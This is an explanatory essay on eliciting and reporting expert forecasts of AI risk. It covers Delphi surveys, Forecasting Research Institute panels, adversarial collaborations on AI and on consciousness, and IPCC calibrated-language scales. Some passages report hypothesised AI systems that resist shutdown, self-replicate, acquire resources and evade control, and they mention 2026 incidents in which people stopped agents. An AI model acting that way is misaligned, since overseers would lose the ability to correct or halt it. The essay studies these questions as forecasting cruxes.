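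People who calculate AI risk from chains of assumptions face the same choice. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%. But Bates thought that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and preferred to show the whole distribution. In the online discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a defender of the geometric mean of odds as the default conceded that there was also a reasonable argument for the simple mean. Sea-level researchers have a similar problem when they turn an expert's few numbers into a full probability distribution. In *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections*, the projected contribution from Antarctica depended considerably on how the researchers interpreted the experts' answers, especially at the extremes.

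Plotting the ten estimates as dots on a line would show panel B's two camps, which none of the three summaries reveals. A report should print the distribution for every probability that might affect a decision. If it also gives a single figure, it should name the formula and explain why the writers chose it.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 24 risks from AI, from toxic content to weapons. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

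In the first round, in September 2025, experts rated the risks they knew about and had the option to explain their ratings. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity to estimate how severe the harm would be by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new precautions specific to AI, and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic" ones. They also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it.

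In October the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with anonymous comments and AI-written summaries, and could change their answers. In November they saw the October results and could change their answers again. The survey software filled in each person's previous answers, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus if at least 90% of the answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. If 100 experts gave ratings with a median of 4, at least 90 of them had to choose 3, 4 or 5, and more than 60 had to choose 4. (A supplement to the study puts the second figure at 50%, so a rating with 55 experts on the median would pass under one version and fail under the other.)

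Under this rule, the experts agreed most often on extreme ratings. They reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap arises because a median of 5, the top of the scale, requires at least half of the experts to choose 5, whereas a median of 3 can occur when far fewer choose 3. The experts generally rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI as the most responsible.

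Saeri and colleagues published average distributions for severity instead of applying a consensus rule. An expert who puts 60 points on "substantial" harm and 20 on "catastrophic" has not given a single answer that could fall within one point of a median. Forcing experts to choose one level would have concealed how unsure they were.

Without new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They rated dangerous AI capabilities highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With pragmatic precautions, both estimates fell to 12%. The estimates for environmental harm, unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power also stayed above 10%, and no estimate fell below 5%.

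These figures are means, so they raise the same problem as panel B. Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are, but their main chart averages everyone's distributions into one curve for each risk. The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% figure runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows only how precisely the survey measured the mean, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. If about 100 experts rated this risk, the interval implies that their individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 24 percentage points. That is more than the mean itself, so many of the experts must have answered well below 21.5% and some far above it. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can chart the spread of individual answers.

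Some of the spread probably comes from experts defining catastrophe differently. One expert may have had a million deaths in mind and another a $100 billion loss, which is a much lower threshold. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and similar exercises put the probability of AI catastrophes by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of their thresholds was 800 million deaths.

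### Whether outliers are less sure

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people whose estimates are far from everyone else's are less confident in them, as might be expected. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI of various abilities would help criminals who attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware. For each item, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They gave a second set of estimates after an online workshop, where the discussion was led by superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a proven record of accurate predictions.

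For each expert, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's range on each item and the distance of their best guess from the group's mean. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose together, and 0 that they were unrelated. The nine experts' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were evidently less sure when they disagreed with the group, while others were about as confident as when they agreed.

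The second kind were not necessarily overconfident. An expert who learns that equally well-informed colleagues disagree has a reason to widen the range, but one who knows something the others don't has a reason to keep it as it is. The group's mean could also be wrong. A report should therefore print each member's range along with the best guess, because readers who see only the best guesses cannot tell a confident minority from a hesitant one.

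The written reasons matter too, partly because they help organisers catch mistakes. One of the nine experts gave a figure three times lower than the starting value for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Another gave identical estimates for AI systems of very different ability. Without an explanation, organisers could mistake either answer for a dissenting view.

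Murray and colleagues also asked an AI model to play five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantity estimates, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did, so a panel that used them to save money would probably report too little disagreement.

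### Who answers, and what they are answering

Most experts invited to these studies do not take part. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people and recruited nine. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those (20%) led to a completed survey. Their other participants came through professional networks or volunteered.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI researchers are seriously worried about catastrophe. If 40% of the worried researchers and 15% of the others reply to a survey, the organisers receive 80 replies from worried researchers and 120 from the rest. The response rate is 20%, and worried researchers make up 40% of respondents but only 20% of the whole group. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than other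 experts. Organisers can check for this bias by putting one short question to a few of the people who declined.

The experts' fields also matter. Saeri's participants estimated severity only for risks in their own areas, where they may be especially worried. When all of them could choose their top three concerns from the full list of risks, only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by votes but 20th by severity.

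The Forecasting Research Institute runs a large recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which makes some of these comparisons possible. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Fewer than a quarter of these experts were computer scientists, which readers might not expect when they see a forecast attributed to "the median expert".

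The newest figures on AI timelines come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026 and based on a panel that answered in April and May. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The groups were further apart on other questions. When asked when an AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person eight hours, experts said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037.

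The institute defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It also asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and people may take a while to agree. The 2050 forecast assumes that this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the forecast's 50% chance for 2050 gives an overall chance of only about 40% by then. Calculated the same way, the chance reaches 50% roughly in the late 2050s.

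The institute adds that experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it comes this century. These dates appear to describe how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree.

An earlier question asked panelists to choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The online post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* objected that panelists could not answer "none of these", so anyone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario still had to choose it. Readers also noticed an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported a question that asked for a prediction about other people's judgments, and the institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

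Summaries of a survey can mislead even when the survey question is sound. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the institute's full report on a February survey told "a very different story" from its blog post. Good Judgment has a stake in the survey because it recruits superforecasters, and the survey asked when AI would beat them at a forecasting test. To avoid misleading readers, writers who cite a survey should give the exact question, the date, the number and fields of the people who answered, and the response rate.

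### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use these probabilities at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid from the laws of physics. Nobody can do either for human extinction caused by AI, because it has never happened and no comparable theory describes how it would. The estimates therefore rest on experts' personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that expressing this judgment as a percentage, which they call "pseudo-quantification", makes speculation look like measurement.

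A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track whose predictions about AI come true, and that they can complement scenarios and other planning methods that don't use numbers. The accountability argument works well for near-term questions. In spring 2026, the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was that AI could complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in this way, and a good record on short-term questions is only weak evidence of skill at judging such a remote one.

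A stronger reply is that officials have to decide anyway, and their decisions imply a judgment about probability even if they never state one. A minister who rejects every estimate and does nothing has in effect treated the risk as too small to justify precautions, and one who imposes strict rules has treated it as large. Words such as "plausible" rest on the same personal judgments as percentages and are harder to check.

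Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is more convincing against a single headline figure. The difference between 4% and 6% is a poor basis for a law when experts' answers run from 1% to 46%, but readers can see how unreliable the figure is only if the report prints all the answers. Researchers who produce such numbers are often cautious about them. Saeri and colleagues describe theirs as summaries of expert belief, not as rates at which catastrophes will occur, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results for decisions yet. They published the numbers because specific figures let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree", after which they can discuss why.

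## Finding out what experts disagree about

A report that prints every expert's forecast shows readers how far apart the experts are, but not why. Seven panel members at 1% and three at 31% might expect different events before 2030, or they might expect the same events and draw different conclusions from them. To find out, a panel can look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The most thorough way to look for them is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together to test or explain their disagreement.

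### Kahneman's proposal

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the phrase "adversarial collaboration" around 2000. When scientists disagree, one usually publishes a criticism, the other replies, and the first answers the reply. Kahneman thought this wasted effort. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, he suggested that the two sides instead write a single article setting out first what they agree on and then what they still dispute.

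According to the Alignment Forum's entry *adversarial collaboration*, Kahneman tried the method with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig. They disagreed about why people who read a description of a politically active woman often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman believed that people judge by how well the description fits a stereotype. Hertwig believed that they understand the word "and" differently from the experimenters. Kahneman and Hertwig ran joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and used the experience to improve the method's rules.

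The opponents first agree on a question both consider important. Before anyone collects data, each side writes down what it predicts and which results would count against its view, because a researcher who has already seen the data can usually interpret it to fit their view. If relations are tense, a neutral arbiter runs the experiment. Both sides then publish the results together, but they can write separate interpretations.

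Kahneman asked only that participants in an adversarial collaboration be willing to accept a draw. He did not expect the losing side to be persuaded, and his Edge lecture on the method used "People don't change their minds" as its motto.

### Income and happiness

In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) explains how Killingsworth and Kahneman reconciled the two findings, with Mellers as facilitator.

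Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed at the outset that both results were sound. Kahneman and Deaton had used more than 450,000 answers to a Gallup survey, which asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt worried for much of it. Killingsworth had prompted 33,391 employed adults on their phones, typically three times a day, to mark how they felt on a continuous scale. If both results were right, extra income might stop helping an unhappy minority at some point but keep helping everyone else.

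Before looking for the levelling-off, the collaborators adjusted for inflation and chose $100,000 as the income at which it should appear. They then reanalysed Killingsworth's data to measure how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income below and above that line, for people at different points in the happiness ranking. At the 15th percentile, the slope dropped from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, it hardly changed, going from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th, it became steeper, which neither side had expected.

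They could also say what each had got wrong. Kahneman and Deaton had measured unhappiness but called it happiness. High earners scored 89% of the maximum on the Gallup questions about positive feelings, so the questions could distinguish unhappy people from the rest but not contented people from delighted ones. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a dementia test, which cannot rank healthy people by intelligence. Killingsworth had plotted only averages, in which the flattening among the least happy people and the steepening among the happiest offset each other.

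This dispute was unusually easy to resolve because both sides trusted the same dataset and needed only to analyse it differently. Killingsworth did the analysis himself, and Deaton took no part and has not endorsed the conclusions. But AI panels have similar disputes. Average employment in exposed jobs can hold steady while employment among young workers falls, and economists who compare only averages could argue about it for years.

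### Rival theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists had proposed at least 29 theories of consciousness by 2021, according to a survey cited by The New York Times (2025), and they usually run experiments to support their own theories. In 2018 a group that became the Cogitate Consortium began planning a test of two of them. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front, broadcasts information about it widely. Supporters of integrated information theory identify consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and they locate it mainly at the back of the brain.

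Leading theorists from both sides helped design the experiment and agreed in advance which results would count as failures. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Neutral teams then showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity with one of three techniques. The teams refined their analysis on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

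| What the teams measured | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the image | The prefrontal cortex has it | The back of the brain has most of it | The prefrontal cortex held the image's category, but not its identity and hardly its orientation |
| Activity while the image stays on screen | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | Activity at the back lasted, but not for orientation; the second burst at the front did not come |
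| Synchrony between regions | A brief link between the front and areas that recognise faces or objects | A lasting link within the back | No lasting link at the back; a link with the front appeared only in analyses outside the main planned test |

Both theories therefore failed on a point that their own supporters had called important. Ferrante and colleagues let the neutral researchers describe the challenges to each theory, gave each side space for its own interpretation, and invited readers to weigh the evidence instead of naming a winner.

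By then the project had caused a quarrel. According to the New York Times, the consortium presented its results in June 2023 and submitted them to *Nature*, which asked the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau to review them. Lau, who has developed his own theory, replied that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. In September he and others published an open letter, with 124 signatories, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, in Daily Nous, quotes the signatories' objection that the experiment had tested "hand-picked auxiliary components" rather than the theory as a whole.

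The critics went further in March 2025, when *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argued that the core claims of integrated information theory can't be tested even in principle. Giulio Tononi, the theory's founder, and his colleagues replied that the 2023 letter "had much fervor and little fact". *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) tried to draw useful lessons from the dispute.

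The critics had a point about the core claims. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each theory's account of where consciousness arises in the brain, and that theorists could change that account while keeping the mathematics. Lau told The New York Times that the results did not seem to have affected the theories. But Anil Seth thought the most anyone could hope for was that other people might change their minds, and those people now have two documented failures to consider. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Tononi, plan to test the same two theories on monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026).

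A collaboration of this kind commits only the people who join it. Lau had no part in choosing the test and saw no reason to accept it. If an AI panel asks its most worried and least worried members to agree on cruxes, a third group could object in the same way, such as researchers who think the panel should discuss present harms instead. The panel should invite these researchers to take part before it settles on the cruxes.

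### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

No experiment today can show whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so researchers have studied what happens when forecasters who disagree try to persuade each other. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, some experts on particular risks and others superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read the reasoning of another mixed team. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts.

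The AI experts and superforecasters had not persuaded each other much, and their forecasts still ended far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups often agreed about AI developments in the near future, however, so their disagreement about extinction had to come mostly from something other than their near-term expectations.

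Some of the near-term forecasts can now be checked. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. When the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions that year, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, despite their good record on other subjects. The experts' specialist knowledge only partly prevented the same mistake.

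Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions showed no clear relationship with their views on long-term risk, so we can't conclude from those questions that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. Someone could also correctly predict that AI will improve quickly but be wrong that this makes it deadly.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Readers of the tournament's results suggested that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for concern, or that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics. To test these explanations, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven people, mostly AI safety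 researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

The participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, they argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's views. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

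| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about five points, but little of that was due to arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning something relevant about the past, which was how often other species had died out after humans arose.

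Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well either. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard and distrusted untested theories. The sceptics knew that the concerned group expected AI systems with almost any goal to seek resources and resist shutdown, a tendency known as instrumental convergence.

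### How a crux works

Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. They consider an event that might happen by 2030, such as an evaluator finding that AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown. The worried expert thinks the event is 40% likely, and would move to 35% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. The sceptic thinks it is 10% likely, and would move to 4% or 0.67%. Each person's answers are consistent, because the two possible future estimates average out to the present one:

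0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%

0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.67% ≈ 1%

The two experts' estimates are 19 percentage points apart today. If the event happens, the gap would grow to 31 points, even though the sceptic's estimate would quadruple. If it doesn't happen, the gap would shrink to about 9 points, almost entirely because the worried expert would lower their estimate. Measured as a ratio, however, the estimates would move closer together in both cases. The worried expert's estimate is now 20 times the sceptic's, and it would be about 9 times as high after the event and 15 times as high without it.

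Each expert also expects the other to be the one who moves. The worried expert expects to stay at 20% on average while the sceptic rises to 2%, which would leave a gap of 18 points. The sceptic expects to stay at 1% on average while the worried expert falls to 12.5%, which would leave a gap of 11.5 points. To handle this, Rosenberg and colleagues pooled the two sides' probabilities for the event, using the geometric mean of odds. In this example the pooled probability is 21%, so the expected gap is 14 points, and resolving the crux would close about a quarter of the disagreement.

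### The cruxes they found

The real cruxes were much weaker. The best one was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer to this question would have narrowed their disagreement more than learning the answer to any other.

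Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Yael would go up to 30.5% if METR made such a finding and down to 19.4% if it didn't, while Blake would hardly move, so the gap would become either 30.3 or 19.2 points. Using a logarithmic scale, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would remove about 5% of the disagreement, or 1.2 points. A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives a reduction of about 1 point.

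Most of this convergence would happen if a few years passed uneventfully. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that. The concerned participants put the chance at 25%, and some of them would find the news reassuring because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous systems in time. The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 do not settle the question by themselves, because people were able to stop the agents.

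Several popular topics were not cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate on learning that the American economy had grown by 4% a year, or that the US government had made companies test AI systems before release. Unexpectedly, participants disagreed about whether much faster growth would be a bad sign. Ten said they would be more worried about catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight said they would be less worried, and four said neither. Some saw such growth as proof that people could control powerful AI, and others saw it as proof that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

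If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics would be more persuaded if other superforecasters became worried. Each group trusted people who reasoned as it did, so a report that quotes only one group's authorities is unlikely to persuade the other.

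A single near-term event could hardly have explained most of the gap. Much can happen between 2030 and 2100, and people who start at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to become much more worried. If they saw more than a one-in-ten chance of later moving above 1%, their estimate should already exceed 0.1%. Several events together might explain more, but the organisers did not ask about combinations.

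### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms, which included AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe fall in human well-being. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen within a thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

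The concerned group and the sceptics had very different dates in mind. Their medians were 35% and 7.6% respectively for the years before 2100, and 1% and 20% for the period from 2200 to 3023. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics expected some important tasks to still need people, robots to lag behind software, and companies or governments to hold back powerful systems.

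Comparing only the two medians overstates the agreement, because at least three-quarters of the concerned participants thought a bad outcome more likely than the median sceptic did. Forecasters also have no track record on thousand-year forecasts. The result is still useful to officials because it shows that people with a very low estimate for 2100 may still expect danger later. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

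Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If there were five such steps, each with an even chance, the probability of extinction would be about 3% on the first view and 97% on the second. Neither group used exactly these numbers, but the estimate depends heavily on which outcome a person treats as the default. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first.

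### What 22 people can show

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, so the 20-point gap does not measure how divided AI experts are in general. The study mostly left out people with estimates between 1% and 10%, who might have changed their minds more easily. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, recommended or approved many of the concerned participants. Each group had eleven people, so its median was the sixth-highest answer, and a few different recruits could have changed it a lot.

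The test was also lopsided, because the organisers gave the sceptics a reading list on AI risk and three sessions with experts who took the risk seriously. The sceptics also put in more than twice as many hours as the worried experts. The project is therefore better evidence that sceptics can remain sceptical after hearing the case for concern than that worried experts would remain worried after studying the opposing case as closely.

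The answers about cruxes were also unreliable. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of these questions and about an hour on a few. One question was how they would react if AI killed people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second. Concerned participants' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe in that case fell from 37% after ten minutes to 17% after an hour, perhaps because some had thought about how governments would respond. And although concerned participants had often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, three of them changed theirs because of news about policy.

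We can still conclude that well-informed people can understand each other's arguments about AI risk yet disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, and that eight weeks of discussion may not change that. The exact ranking of the cruxes and the 5% figure are much less certain.

### Other evidence on why AI experts differ

Misunderstanding may contribute more to disagreement among AI experts who have not spent weeks on the subject. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they broadly saw AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety concepts like this one.

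That pattern does not show that ignorance causes scepticism. People who find the subject unconvincing have less reason to read about it, and the sceptics in the 2023 project stayed sceptical after learning the arguments. But a panel should check that its members know the main arguments on both sides before it describes their disagreement as considered.

Opponents can also find common ground by writing together. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. In 2025 the two groups published a joint text. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of artificial general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. This narrowed much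 of their dispute to whether anyone will build such a system in the near future. A joint text offers less protection against wishful interpretation than predictions fixed in advance, but a panel could write one in days.

### Printing the causes

A consensus report could list the causes of a disagreement in a short table, like the one below for the two groups in the 2023 collaboration.

| What they disagree about | Concerned group | Sceptics | Evidence that could narrow the gap |
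|---|---|---|---|
| When AI will overtake people | Within decades | Probably after several centuries | Progress in robotics and on tasks that still need people |
| Whether advanced AI will have dangerous goals | Very likely | Possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely | Tests of whether AI systems seek power or resist shutdown |
| Whether AI could kill everyone | Yes, once it is far more capable than people | Extremely difficult, even if it could kill many | Progress in lethal technologies |
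| How society will respond | Competition will make developers careless | People will react as the danger grows | What governments and companies do after serious incidents |
| What counts as good evidence | Theoretical arguments can justify action | Observed behaviour matters much more | Probably nothing soon |

An official who saw only "0.12% to 20%" might order another round of forecasts. With the table, the official could see that tests of whether AI systems resist shutdown would inform both groups, while a theoretical breakthrough in alignment would reassure only one. The official could also decide what to do if METR reported the dangerous abilities, while no one yet had a reason to reinterpret that finding.

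Listing the causes of disagreement also shows which disputes more research is unlikely to settle. If two groups differ over how far to trust untested theory, a government cannot wait for them to agree. It has to choose precautions that make sense under both views, or decide openly which view to act on. The listed causes can be wrong, because people do not always know why they hold a belief. A panel should ask each side to check how the other has described its views before publication, as the participants in 2023 did on their calls.

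## What readers take hedged wording to mean

Most writers use hedges when they describe what a panel's members believe and why, but readers often take a hedge to mean something other than what the writer intended. Since about 2000 the IPCC has tried to prevent this with calibrated language, which gives hedges fixed meanings, and psychologists have tested the result on thousands of readers. AI reports mostly use hedges that have no fixed meaning, so their readers have less help interpreting them.

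### The IPCC's two scales

In their fifth and sixth assessments, IPCC authors followed the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which sets out one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
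| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The probabilities can come from statistics, models or experts' judgments. When authors can give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give it instead of the term.

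Confidence describes how well founded a finding is, on five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one level. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading that level as a probability. Someone might give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to one of two unknown boxers winning, but they would have very high confidence in the first figure and very little in the second. IPCC authors may use "about as likely as not" only for the coin, because the guidance rules out using that phrase to express a lack of knowledge.

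A single confidence level can hide whether evidence or agreement is lacking. Authors might write "medium confidence" because a few small studies all point the same way, or because many good studies have left researchers divided. An official cannot tell from the phrase whether to fund more research or ask each camp for its reasons. Authors should explain their ratings in the full chapter, but many officials read only the summary.

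When evidence is limited and agreement is low, IPCC authors are supposed to report those two ratings without a confidence level. In a 2018 survey of IPCC authors, only 12% said they would do this (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022, *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*). The guidance also lists what to look for in evidence (its type, amount, quality and consistency) but includes little on how to measure agreement. In a 2014 review of criticisms of both scales, quoted in Curry's *IPCC and treatment of uncertainties*, Carolina Adler and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn report the complaint that neither scale systematically identifies areas of ignorance or controversy.

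Likelihood terms can hide disagreement just as well. Seven panel members who put a catastrophe at 1% and three who put it at 31% could all sign a sentence calling it "unlikely", and all be using the word correctly. The median sceptic and the median worried participant in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who put it at 0.12% and 20%, could sign it too. Adding "(0–33%)" after the word would not reveal the split.

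### How the public reads the terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each one, they moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors had in mind, then marked the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also click a button to see the IPCC's table of what each term means, and the rest saw a range of numbers beside each term.

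| Term | Official meaning | Median answer, no numbers in the sentence | Median answer, numbers beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences included no numbers, readers' median answers for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same. Readers also differed a great deal, and a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Awkward wording may have contributed, since three of the six sentences with negative terms contained a second negative, as in "very unlikely that hot extremes... will not continue to become more frequent". But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

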